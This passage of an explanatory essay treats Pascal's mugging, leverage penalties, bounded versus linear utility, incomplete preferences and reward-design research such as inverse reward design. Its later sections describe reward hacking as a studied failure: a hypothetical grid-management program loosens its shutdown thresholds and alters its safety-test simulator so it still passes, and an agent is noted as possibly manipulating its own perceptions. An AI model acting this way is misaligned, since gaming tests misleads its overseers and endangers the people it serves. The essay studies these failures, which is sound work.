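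The deputy can therefore keep asking the director questions one at a time. Some bounded function fits her answer whether she would trade 10^15 certain lives for an even chance of 10^30 or only for a near certainty of 10^30. The theorems restrict her only when she answers the whole infinite series of questions. If she says every time that ten times as many lives are ten times as good, she must give up Dominance or another of the principles that conflict with unbounded utility. She might be surer of her answers than of a principle about infinite gambles, in line with an older comment, "The utility function is not up for grabs," which Christiano quoted in the discussion of his essay.

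## Lowering the probability of high stakes instead of the utility

If the utility function must stay fixed, perhaps the prior can be changed instead. Suppose the director is sure that she values lives linearly and equally sure that she should not pay the mugger. These convictions conflict under a complexity prior, because the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. She could look for a prior under which the probability shrinks at least as fast as the stakes grow.

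### Why few people can have so much influence

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason for such a prior in a comment on Yudkowsky's original post. In a world of n people, only a few can each control the fate of all the others. A person picked at random is therefore very unlikely to be one of them, and anyone who thinks she might be should start from that low probability.

Yudkowsky made this more exact in 2013, in *Pascal's Muggle*. Suppose that at most 10 people can share responsibility for an event, and that at most 10 events can settle any one person's fate. Then at most 100 people are responsible for each person's fate. In a population of N, this allows at most 100 × N pairs of a responsible person and someone whose fate she settles. Anyone who settles the fates of n people accounts for n of those pairs, so there are at most 100 × N/n such people, or a fraction 100/n of the population.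 This fraction is the leverage penalty. The factor of 100 hardly matters when n is enormous, and most discussions use 1/n.

With linear utility, the penalty offsets the larger stakes. A 1/n chance of saving n lives is worth one life whether n is a thousand or 3↑↑↑3, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number. Only evidence can change the offer's value. If the director sees something that is k times more likely when the story is true than when it is false, the odds are multiplied by k and the offer is worth about k lives.

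In her decision, the penalty for being able to save 10^30 people is 10^-30. She can give the project a chance of one in 10^20 only if her evidence, including everything she knows about her own place in history, favors it by ten billion to one. Then the project is worth 10^10 lives, as before. If her evidence favors it by only 100 to 1, the project is worth 100 lives and she should fund the vaccines. Her choice now depends on whether the evidence is stronger than 1,000 to 1, and she no longer needs to know how many lives are at stake.

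Evidence strong enough to overcome a tiny prior probability is easier to find than it sounds. Yudkowsky guessed very loosely that the universe within our reach could support 10^80 centuries of life, and he put the prior probability of being among the early humans on whom all of it depends at around 10^-68. About 226 bits of evidence can overcome that prior, and a person's eyes send the brain roughly a million bits a second. Hardly anyone in the far future will see the inside of a present-day office, so looking around one provides enough evidence that you are an early human.

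The penalty has to be applied on top of a complexity prior, not in place of it. If the chance of saving n people were exactly 1/n, paying the mugger five dollars would save one life on average. In one of Yudkowsky's dialogues, the victim instead offers a penny to save a five-hundredth as many people. That is 500 times as probable, so the penny would also save one life on average. And if every n had a 1/n chance, each would add one life to the expected total, which would grow without limit. With the complexity prior as well, each hypothesis adds only its complexity weight, and those weights add up to no more than 1.

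### The torn sky

In the dialogue that gives the essay its name, a man who uses the leverage penalty refuses to pay a mugger five dollars to save a googolplex people. He still refuses after the mugger's clothes turn into black robes with galaxies in their folds, a gap edged with blue fire opens in the sky, and people in the next street scream. Yudkowsky calls him a Muggle, after the people without magic in the Harry Potter novels.

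The man would need about a googol bits of evidence to overcome a prior of one in a googolplex, more than any brain can take in. Yudkowsky's very generous limit for what a person could learn in a century is evidence of 10^(10^26) to 1, far short of the required 10^(10^100) to 1. Long before the evidence became strong enough, the man would have to conclude that his neurons had become scrambled.

This is less stubborn than it seems. In a world with a googolplex people, even if only one person in 10^1000 hallucinated exactly this scene, there would be 10^(10^100 − 1000) such people, and only a handful who really faced a mugger with such powers. Someone who saw the sky tear open would therefore almost certainly be hallucinating.

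Yudkowsky later realized that the man should pay anyway, even while practically certain that the mugger is lying. Suppose a hole in the sky is a billion times more likely to appear if the mugger is honest, and he now promises to save 3↑↑↑3 lives. Seeing the hole raises the probability of his story from 1/3↑↑↑3 to 10^9/3↑↑↑3, so paying five dollars saves an expected billion lives. Yudkowsky suspected that this reasoning was too clever, but he thought it less stupid than ignoring a hole in the sky.

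### Copies of the agent

Critics of linear utility have described a case that Hanson's counting doesn't cover. Suppose there are 3↑↑↑3 copies of the director. A being with the mugger's powers will approach one of them, offer no evidence, and kill all the others if she refuses to pay. Since the copies reason alike, it doesn't matter which one the being picks, so the hypothesis involves no lucky coincidence that would justify lowering its probability. Under updateless decision theory, an agent follows the policy that looked best before she saw any evidence. If the hypothesis is true, a director who chooses a policy for all her copies this way saves nearly 3↑↑↑3 lives by paying, and the hypothesis's probability is far higher than 1/3↑↑↑3.

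A smaller example shows why choosing a policy in advance undoes the penalty. In it, the world is equally likely to contain one person or two, and a bookmaker offers each person a bet that it contains two. If everyone stakes $1.50 to win $1, they lose $1.50 in total in the one-person world and win $2 in total in the two-person world. Someone who cares about total winnings should therefore adopt the policy of betting, just as if they counted only their own winnings and the larger world were twice as likely. In general, a world of n people gets n times the weight, which cancels the 1/n chance of being the person who matters.

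Defenders of the penalty answered that the director must also consider a world with 3↑↑↑3 copies of her and no such being, where ordinary swindlers approach one copy in ten billion. Suppose this world is 10^30 times as probable as the one with the being. Paying would cost the copies in the swindlers' world an average of $5 × 10^-10 each, while in the world with the being it would save a life for almost every copy. Given the difference in probability, paying is worthwhile only if a life is worth more than $5 × 10^20.

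One of the critics then considered larger worlds. Among (3↑↑↑3)^2 copies, 3↑↑↑3 might each meet a real being who controls 3↑↑↑3 lives. This possibility favors paying and outweighs everything considered so far. The possibility of a world of the same size with only swindlers favors refusing, and outweighs it in turn. A world with (3↑↑↑3)^3 copies favors paying again, and so on. The verdict keeps alternating, like the running total of 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …. The critic had first argued that people with linear utility ought to pay the mugger, but now concluded that linear utility doesn't determine whether they should.

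The series would stop if the inhabitants of each world shared a fixed measure, or amount of reality, as Yudkowsky tentatively suggested. But someone in a crowded world would then matter less than someone in a sparsely populated one. The director would have abandoned the idea that each additional life counts in full, which was her reason for not changing the utility function.

### Worlds of size n

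*Pascal’s Mugging, Finite or Unbounded Resources?* proposes a penalty based on the size of the mugger's world instead of the agent's position in it. We know nothing about the scale of a world outside our own, and a common way to express such ignorance is to make the probability of size n proportional to 1/n. A size between 10 and 100 is then about as likely as one between 100 and 1,000. These probabilities have an infinite sum, so the essay adds a second factor. A world of size n could simulate universes of roughly n different sizes, so the chance that it would simulate one of ours is about 1/n. Multiplying the two gives 1/n^2, which has a finite sum. The expected loss from a threat to n people is then n × 1/n^2, or 1/n of a life, which shrinks as the mugger names a larger number.

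A complexity prior, by contrast, gives a number like 3↑↑↑3 far more probability than its neighbors because it is easy to describe. The essay's author sees no reason why the size of a world should be easy to describe, and adds that a program simulating n people must be about as complex as n, since it has to keep track of them all. A reader answered that complexity measures the length of a program, not the memory it uses. A short program can print the first 3↑↑↑↑3 digits of pi, though hardly anyone expects them to follow a pattern, and one might likewise produce a vast and varied population.

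The requirement that probabilities add up to 1 does not justify the 1/n prior. It rules out giving every large n a probability above 1/n, but some values of n can have much more than that if others have less. A complexity prior gives 3↑↑↑3 far more than 1/n and almost every other number of that size next to nothing. Even 1/n^2 is not small enough for linear utility. It keeps the expected utility small when a mugger names one large number, but adding up n × 1/n^2 for every n gives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit.

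The same reader doubted that the prior was anyone's real reason for refusing. The reader predicted that the essay's author would still refuse to pay the mugger if the argument for the prior turned out to be flawed.

### A theory too large to believe

In Yudkowsky's story, a few days after the man refuses the mugger, a colleague at his physics institute shows him her dark-energy equations. They fit all the data but would allow a googolplex people to exist. If they are true, people alive today could prevent all those lives by destroying civilization. Only about a hundred billion people have ever lived, so the man's own share of the influence over that future can hardly be less than one part in ten trillion. He thinks the prior probability of having so much influence is about one in a googolplex, so he tells her that the equations must be wrong.

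The penalty applies only to believing both that the equations are true and that he is an early human whose descendants could use them. He could accept the equations and decide instead that he is hallucinating, or that something always stops civilizations like ours before they get that far. This hardly helps him, because he would still be nearly certain of something extraordinary, and his only reason would be the number of people who might otherwise live.

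Readers of the essay asked why decision theory should bear on which physical theories are true. *Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky): Pascal’s Muggle Infinitesimal Priors and Strong Evidence* calls the penalty "a crude hack" that people use because they have already fixed the utility function and can change only the probabilities. Its author would refuse the mugger as a matter of policy, because paying attracts more muggers. Once the sky opened, however, he would pay, because nobody with such powers needs to lie for five dollars. A commenter objected that, without the penalty, even a tiny chance of saving a googolplex lives outweighs any worry about attracting muggers.

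Hanson's reasoning is more than a hack, because he counts positions, and his argument would be equally good for someone who cared about nobody. Yudkowsky points out that one can restate it for a network of causes and effects with no people in it. But *Tactics against antipascal mugging* notes that the mugger could threaten to make a single person suffer with an intensity of 3↑↑↑3. Being able to affect one person isn't rare, so counting positions doesn't make this threat improbable. To block it, the director would have to lower its probability in proportion to the utility at stake. A colleague who thought there was a limit to how bad pain could be would not need to, so the two of them would disagree about what a brain can feel because they had different values.

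*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends priors that penalize large effects, even if people adopt them to avoid reckless decisions. It compares them to Occam's razor. Suppose a coin lands heads 99 times. If every sequence of 100 tosses was equally likely at the start, the 100th toss still has an even chance of landing tails. To learn from experience, a person must favor some patterns before seeing any evidence, and she can't justify this from experience without arguing in a circle. If we accept Occam's razor because we can't manage without it, perhaps we can accept a penalty on high stakes for the same reason. The penalty would still allow some long shots, such as voting in a close election with N voters, where one vote has about a 1/N chance of changing a result that affects N people.

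A commenter replied that usefulness is too weak a test. A person could favor simple theories on every subject except one, where she favors a complicated theory she likes, and still learn well about everything else. The dark-energy case raises another problem, because Occam's razor favors the colleague's equations, which are simple and fit the data. The physicist therefore needs the penalty to outweigh the same principle that is supposed to justify it.

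### Real and imagined evidence

Yudkowsky did not want to reason like the physicist. He wrote that if the sky really opened, he would conclude that his original probability had been too small, rather than just multiply it by a billion, and would hand over the five dollars and listen. Someone with sound probabilities should hardly ever see evidence of ten billion to one for a claim she had given one chance in 10^100. If she does, a mistake in her prior is the better explanation. The physicist could reason in the same way and accept the equations.

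In the dialogue, the mugger tries to turn this against him. If Yudkowsky would take the story seriously after seeing the sky open, he must already give it some probability:

P(story) ≥ P(torn sky) × P(story, given the torn sky)

Suppose he gives himself one chance in 10^12 of ever seeing the sky open, and would then give the story one chance in 1,000. The story's probability today is therefore at least 10^-15. If his utility is linear in lives and 3↑↑↑3 lives are at stake, he should pay now, without waiting for the sky to open.

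Yudkowsky revises his prior when he sees the evidence but refuses to when someone asks him to imagine it, and he admits that this is inconsistent. His excuse is that he has limited computing power. Someone might give a mathematical theorem a probability of 50 percent, then see a lemma that makes it obvious and give the theorem and the lemma together 90 percent. Two claims can't be more probable together than either is alone, but people who can't work out all the consequences of their beliefs in advance will sometimes make this mistake. He adds that he can't raise the probability of every claim just because he might be mistaken about it, since his probabilities would then add up to more than 1.

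Critics reply that the example of the lemma supports the mugger. A mathematician changes her mind about the theorem as soon as she thinks of the lemma, so thinking of the torn sky should be enough to change someone's mind about the mugger's story. By Yudkowsky's own estimate of what a brain can take in, nobody could consider as many as 10^(10^26) separate hypotheses, so a person could give each one she considers a probability of at least 1/10^(10^26) without the total exceeding 1. And if the story had a probability of 1/3↑↑↑3, the chance of ever finding good reason to raise it to 10^-15 would be at most 10^15/3↑↑↑3. Someone who can easily imagine changing her mind doesn't believe the chance is that small.

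The critics also propose a test with ordinary money. After tearing open the sky, the mugger mentions that if he is telling the truth about the 3↑↑↑3 lives, a particular bankrupt airline will be flying again within a year. A bookmaker later offers odds of a million to one against the airline's return. Many people would bet a few dollars on the airline. Someone who still gave the mugger's story a probability of 10^9/3↑↑↑3 would treat the tip as worthless, since he linked it only to a claim she considered almost certainly false.

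These objections are good. Limited computing power can explain why someone hasn't noticed what her beliefs imply, but not why she should keep ignoring an implication after the mugger has pointed it out.

### A choice that nobody will face

Yudkowsky said he felt "a bit nervous" about the man who pays five dollars under the torn sky while believing he has only a 10^9/3↑↑↑3 chance of doing any good. One critic takes this as an admission that Yudkowsky's own utility is bounded, because someone with linear utility should be delighted to buy that chance of saving 3↑↑↑3 lives for five dollars. If the purchase seems wrong, the linear function gives the wrong answer.

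An agent that revised its prior as Yudkowsky recommends would never make this purchase. At first it would give the story a probability of about 1/3↑↑↑3 and refuse. When the sky opened, it would raise that probability to something like one in 1,000 and pay, without ever assigning a probability in between. The critic thinks this doesn't defend linear utility, because a function that would lead an agent to choose wrongly in some situation doesn't describe what the agent cares about, even if there is an elaborate argument that the agent will never face that situation.

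The deputy has been saying much the same to the treasurer, but here the all-cases view counts against linear utility. The treasurer wanted to excuse his cap because it fails only in cases that never come up. Defending linear utility by saying that nobody will ever face its bad choices relies on the same excuse, so if the deputy rejects that excuse for the cap, she has to reject it for linear utility too.

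However, the critic is not entirely fair to Yudkowsky. In the version of the story that Yudkowsky prefers, Yudkowsky pays too, and offers another twenty dollars for further requests. So his nervousness seems to be about what the man believes rather than what the man does. Anyone who sees a burning hole in the sky and still gives the story a probability of 10^9/3↑↑↑3 has failed to learn from what they saw. Yudkowsky also never says that paying at those odds would be wrong, or that linear utility is safe because the case can't arise. He recommends the jump in probability because he thinks it's the right response to astonishing evidence.

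The objection is stronger against his assumption that 3↑↑↑3 lives are worth something like 3↑↑↑3 times as much as one. Before the sky opens, he infers from his refusal to pay that he must give the story a probability of about 1/3↑↑↑3 or less. This follows only if the assumption holds. With a low enough bound on his utility, he could give the story one chance in 10^15 and still refuse to pay.

The deputy can find out which explanation is right by fixing the odds herself, as in the standard gamble. Suppose a machine that everyone trusts gives a 1 in 10^100 chance of saving 10^110 people, and a ticket costs as much as saving one child for certain. Someone who would buy the ticket can consistently value lives linearly and still refuse the mugger, because she thinks his story is too unlikely to justify paying him. Someone who would save the child has a reason to refuse the mugger that doesn't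 depend on how likely she thinks his story is, and lowering its probability would only obscure that reason.

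## Settling values in advance or leaving them open

The deputy's trusted machine could reveal how much the director cares about 10^110 lives, but that doesn't mean anyone needs to write the answer down. Suppose the director is about to retire, and the board asks her to record how the foundation values outcomes, for her successor and for a program that will buy its vaccines. The treasurer advises her to cover thousands and billions of lives but nothing larger. He now argues that working out a value takes effort, and that a mistake about a case that never arises harms nobody.

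### What it costs to write values down

A short rule can cover many cases. "One unit per life saved" applies to any number of lives. Most of the effort goes into checking that the director accepts what the rule implies, and each new kind of case needs another check.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculated how much a designer would have to convey to a very capable agent. In their model, the agent knows exactly what each plan would bring about and pursues an imperfect copy of the designer's preferences. In the simplest version, every outcome is either safe or unsafe, a share s of outcomes are safe, and the agent can attain any given outcome with probability a. If the agent is to end up somewhere safe with probability V, its goal must contain at least this many bits of information about the designer's preferences:

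(1/a) × [V log₂(V/s) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − s))]

Suppose one outcome in a million is safe and the designer would settle for safety half the time. The part in square brackets is then about 9 bits. If the agent can attain one outcome in 1,000, the designer must convey at least 9,000 bits, and if it can attain one in a billion, at least 9 billion. The factor 1/a appears because the designer doesn't know which outcomes the agent will be able to attain, so she has to identify enough safe ones to include one it can. For software that maintains a company's code, Marklund and colleagues guess that describing a single outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes.

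These figures are based on the assumption that knowing the value of one outcome tells you nothing about the value of any other. People don't learn values this way. Someone who knows that it is bad for a flood to drown one village doesn't need to be told separately about the next. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share a value, and argue that grouping would hardly lower the figures. But they assume that the agent can attain either every outcome in a group or none, which is often false.

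The treasurer can still cite the result as a reason not to attempt a complete list, though he may like their conclusion less. They argue that if a designer can't convey enough information, a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe, so she should limit what it can do. They also prove that an agent whose goal contains very little information can still do some good if it stays close to a harmless default.

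### An improbable outcome that changes today's choice

Suppose the purchasing program counts every dose delivered as one unit of utility. The director would see no use for more than ten billion doses, which is more than one for every living person, but she didn't write that down because no order could plausibly be so large. Supplier A delivers 1,000 doses a day and supplier B delivers 900. B's factory has old control software, and the program estimates a one in 10^12 chance per order that the software will fail and the factory will deliver 10^15 doses.

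| | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| Doses on an ordinary day | 1,000 | 900 |
| Expected utility as written | 1,000 | 900 + 10^-12 × 10^15 = 1,900 |
| Expected utility as intended | 1,000 | 900 + 10^-12 × 10^10 = 900.01 |

With one order a day, the factory would fail about once in 2.7 billion years. But the program buys from B every day, so the foundation loses about 36,500 doses a year because of a mistake about something that will almost certainly never happen.

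In general, a mistake of size E about an outcome with probability p changes an option's expected utility by p × E. The suppliers differ by 100 doses, so at a probability of 10^-12 any mistake larger than 10^14 in B's favor reverses the choice. If no utility could be below zero or above 10^10, one such mistake could shift the total by at most a hundredth of a dose. The treasurer's argument therefore works for a function with a low enough bound, provided the mistakes are few. Ten thousand of them, all in B's favor, could still add up to 100 doses. (Ignoring tiny probabilities would also fix the program's choice, with the drawbacks described earlier.)

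The figure of 10^-12 also holds only if nobody is trying to make the factory fail. If the program found a wording for an order that raised the chance to one in a million, it would value that order at a billion doses. An agent's goals and abilities partly determine which situations are plausible. Computer scientists call it reward hacking when an agent finds an effective but unintended way to score well. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that the agent is often optimizing its objective exactly as specified.

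Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical program that manages an electricity grid. Its designers reward it for having few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the program loosens the thresholds that trigger them, and then alters the simulator so that it still passes the tests. A designer could forbid either trick once she had thought of it, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

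### Leaving some outcomes unranked

The director could leave her preferences open where she has no firm opinion. Suppose A is a future in which 10^15 people live much as we do, and B is one in which 10^30 people live lives we would barely recognize. She prefers neither. If she were indifferent between them, adding one good life to A would make her prefer A. It doesn't, so her preferences are incomplete. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes completeness, so it can't show that she is irrational.

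The usual argument for completeness is that gaps can lead to losses. In 1997 the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested an example of this kind. Let A− be A with one good life fewer. The director has A, and someone offers her B in exchange. She may accept, since she has no preference between them. She may then swap B for A− for the same reason, and end up with A− when she could have kept A. Decision theorists call this a dominated strategy, because another strategy would have been better for her in some respect and worse in none.

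But her preferences only permitted this loss, and she could have refused either trade. One reply is that she can avoid all such losses by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. After giving up A, she would then keep B. If her preferences are transitive and she knows what offers are coming, this policy never requires her to choose against a preference. Suppose she has turned down X and must choose between Y and Z, and the policy rules out Y because it is worse than X. Taking Z would go against her preferences only if Z were worse than Y. Z would then also be worse than X, so she would have foreseen that both remaining options were worse than X and kept X.

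The details of the policy matter. If she traded only for things she preferred to what she had, she would also avoid ending up with A−. But if someone offered her B for A, and would then offer a slightly improved version of A for B, she would refuse the first trade and never get the improvement.

Johan Gustafsson, who published a book on these arguments in 2022, holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still bring about. Suppose two people both have B and can swap it for A−, but one gave up A earlier and the other never had it. The policy forbids the swap only for the first, although both face the same possible futures. This is a little odd, but people often take account of what they have already given up, and it's hard to see what harm this does. The argument shows that an agent with gaps needs a memory, but it doesn't show that the agent has to fill the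 gaps.

Gaps cause another problem, which a memory doesn't solve. Suppose the director writes only that saving 10^30 people is worth between 10^15 and 10^30 units. The project with one chance in 10^20 of saving them is then worth between 10^-5 and 10^10 units. The vaccines are worth 1,000, so her successor can't rank the two grants. If the project's chance were one in 10^28, the gap wouldn't matter, because the project would be worth at most 100 units, less than the vaccines.

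### When a theory's terms disappear

Some blanks are unintentional, because a designer has to describe outcomes in the terms she knows, and a later theory may not use them. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagined an agent that understands classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. When the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model of the world may not include atoms, leaving it unable to apply its goal. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis, since philosophers use "ontology" for an account of what exists.

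One could avoid the crisis by defining utility in terms of what the agent perceives, because its sensors stay the same. He had already questioned that approach and warned that such an agent may try to manipulate its own perceptions. He proposed translating the old utility function into the new model instead.

In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five places. To translate its goal, it looks for the old places that best correspond to each new one. A computer search produced this translation, the best from ten random starting points:

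| New place | Corresponding old place |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The search also finds a translation from old places to new ones, and judges the two translations by how well each model can reproduce the other's behavior. For instance, an agent that moves right from new place 3 arrives at new place 4. To predict this with the old model, the agent translates new place 3 into old places 2 and 3, moves each one step right to get 3 and 4, and translates the result back. This gives a probability of 36 percent to place 4, which is correct, 50 percent to place 5 and 14 percent to place 3. The penalty is the logarithm of 1/0.36, or about 1.5 bits. The search adds up these penalties for every place and move, in both directions of translation, along with similar penalties for wrong predictions about what the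 agent will see, and tries to minimize the total.

Each new place then gets the average utility of the old places that correspond to it. Here the right end gets 1 and everywhere else gets 0, as one would hope. If the four old places had utilities of 0, 10, 20 and 30, the five new ones would get 0, 10, about 15, 20 and 30.

De Blanc called his method ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states, and it takes too much computation for large ones. A faster computer wouldn't fix how it assigns values. The middle place gets 15 because of its position in the corridor, and nobody has asked whether the designer cares about it that much. If the director's successor learns that most future people will be computer simulations, the translation can match them to the old idea of a person by their behavior, but that doesn't settle whether a simulated life matters as much as hers.

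The deputy wants a utility for every possible outcome, but nobody can assign one to outcomes that their concepts don't yet describe. She can answer that she was asking how much people would care in such situations, and that they don't have to work it out today.

### A stated goal as evidence

De Blanc ended with the open problem of how an agent should work out the rest of its utilities when its designer has specified them for only some states. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed handling a similar problem by treating the function a designer writes down, which engineers call a reward function, as evidence of what she wants, and as good evidence only about the situations she had in mind.

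Their example is a robot that has to reach a target. Its designer, Alice, expects dirt paths and grass lawns, so she writes a function that rewards reaching the target quickly and penalizes driving on grass. She forgets that the robot might meet lava. A robot that took the function literally could drive into the lava.

The robot instead asks which true preferences would have led Alice to write this function. It assumes that she tends to write functions that lead to good behavior in the environment she expects. In the formula, w stands for her possible true preferences, F for the behavior her written function produces in that environment, and V(F, w) for how good that behavior is according to w:

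P(w | written function) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × V(F, w)) / Z(w)

The number β measures how skilled she is at writing such functions. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β × V) over all the functions she could have written.

Suppose she could have written only two functions, one that penalizes grass and sends the robot the long way around on dirt, and one that ignores grass and sends it straight across the lawn. If she cares about the grass, the long way is worth 3 to her and the shortcut 0. If she doesn't, the long way is worth 2 and the shortcut 3. With β equal to 1, she would write the penalty with a probability of e^3/(e^3 + e^0), or 95 percent, if she cares, and e^2/(e^2 + e^3), or 27 percent, if she doesn't. A robot that started with even odds and saw that she wrote the penalty should now be 78 percent sure that she cares about grass. But it has learned nothing about lava, because the environment she expected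 had none, and the function she wrote would have worked equally well there whatever she thought of lava.

The robot still has to decide what to do about its uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximizing expected reward under uncertain values is the same as acting on the average value. If the robot thought lava equally likely to be worth −10 and +10, the average would be zero and it would drive through. They instead had the robot draw a sample of possible preferences and choose the route whose worst result across the sample was best.

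In simulation, the training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, while lava covered 5 percent of the ground in the test maps. Robots that used the method drove onto lava less often than robots that took the function literally, even in a harder version where the robots had no lava detector and received only 50 numbers describing each patch of ground. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first labeled every patch as dirt, grass or target, because it could label lava as the target.

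Suppose the director wrote "one unit per life saved" while thinking of campaigns that save thousands. She would have written that whether her values fit the linear function or the one capped at 10^15 lives, so her successor shouldn't treat it as evidence for one over the other. If he assumes the worst case, as the robot does, he goes by the capped function and funds the vaccines. If he averages the two functions, he funds the project. The choice between assuming the worst and averaging matters more here than the evidence about what the director meant.

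Assuming the worst has drawbacks of its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that their robot would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. The result can depend on an arbitrary choice of zero point. And the robot can't infer the right values if its list of possible preferences contains nothing close to them.

They expected that it would be important to ask the designer follow-up questions. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), the robot looks for unusual environments where the current function probably fails, and asks the designer about them before anyone uses the function. This is close to what the deputy does with the director. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) found that the original method, which asks no questions, violated users' expectations in almost every case tested. However, that paper was proposing a rival method, and its comparison used standard planning problems.

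More recent work has kept the idea that a written function is reliable only in familiar situations. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that the written and true functions are correlated in the situations an existing policy usually reaches. They train an agent to do well under the worst true function that fits this assumption. In five simulated tasks, including traffic control and managing a pandemic, their agents had better worst-case results than an earlier method that penalizes agents for departing from the existing policy. But in situations that policy never reaches, the assumption puts no limit on how bad outcomes might be under the true function. Liu and colleagues left runs that reached such situations out of their reward figures and reported separately how often agents reached them. Their results are therefore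 little help with the unfamiliar cases on which the deputy and the treasurer disagree.

Automating the designer's job doesn't remove the problem either. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tests methods in which a language model writes reward functions and revises them based on how agents trained on them behave. In a small study with two human judges, some of the resulting agents scored well on benchmarks but behaved in unnatural or harmful ways.

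### Postponing the question

The treasurer could tell the successor to put off deciding how to value enormous populations until somebody has the power to create them. *Pascal’s Mugging, Finite or Unbounded Resources?* lists this among several ways to deal with unbounded resources and calls it "practical if thoroughly unsatisfying". People will probably never need the answer, and if they do, they will have had time to work out the mathematics. By then they will also know more physics, so they won't have to choose the scale of a bounded function by guessing how large the universe is.

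But the same essay points out that any chance of meeting unbounded resources later should already affect what we do. Suppose the successor can spend a grant either on vaccines that save 1,000 people or on an asteroid survey that makes human extinction slightly less likely. If humanity survives, 10^30 people will live, and he counts each of them as a life saved. If the survey reduces the risk by one in a billion, it is worth 10^6 units under the capped function and 10^21 under the linear one. Both are more than the vaccines are worth, so he can fund the survey without choosing between the functions. If it reduces the risk by one in 10^13, it is still worth 10^17 units under the linear function but only 100 under the capped one, which is less than the vaccines. He then has to decide now how much those lives matter, because if everyone dies, nobody will be left to decide later.

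He might say that we know too little about such a future to tell whether anything we do now would make it better or worse, so the possibilities cancel out. The essay considers this reply too, and its author admits it feels like dodging the question. The reply is least convincing for extinction, which would almost certainly stop humanity from using the resources well.

Other opportunities disappear once the facts are known. Tom and Eve could make their deal only while neither knew how much computation the universe allows. If Tom waits until he learns that it allows an enormous amount, Eve has no reason to give him $100,000.

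Postponing is also harder for someone who designs an agent than for someone who is deciding only for herself. The director can decline to think about 10^30 lives, but a program that follows "one unit per life saved" already assigns them a value and will act on it. To leave the question open, the designer would have to give the program several possible functions, or have it ask a person before it acts on a case she didn't consider. Marklund and colleagues suggest that agents might keep learning people's preferences while they work. The purchasing program would then need to ask about the 10^15 doses before placing its first order with supplier B, although the chance of receiving them is one in 10^12.
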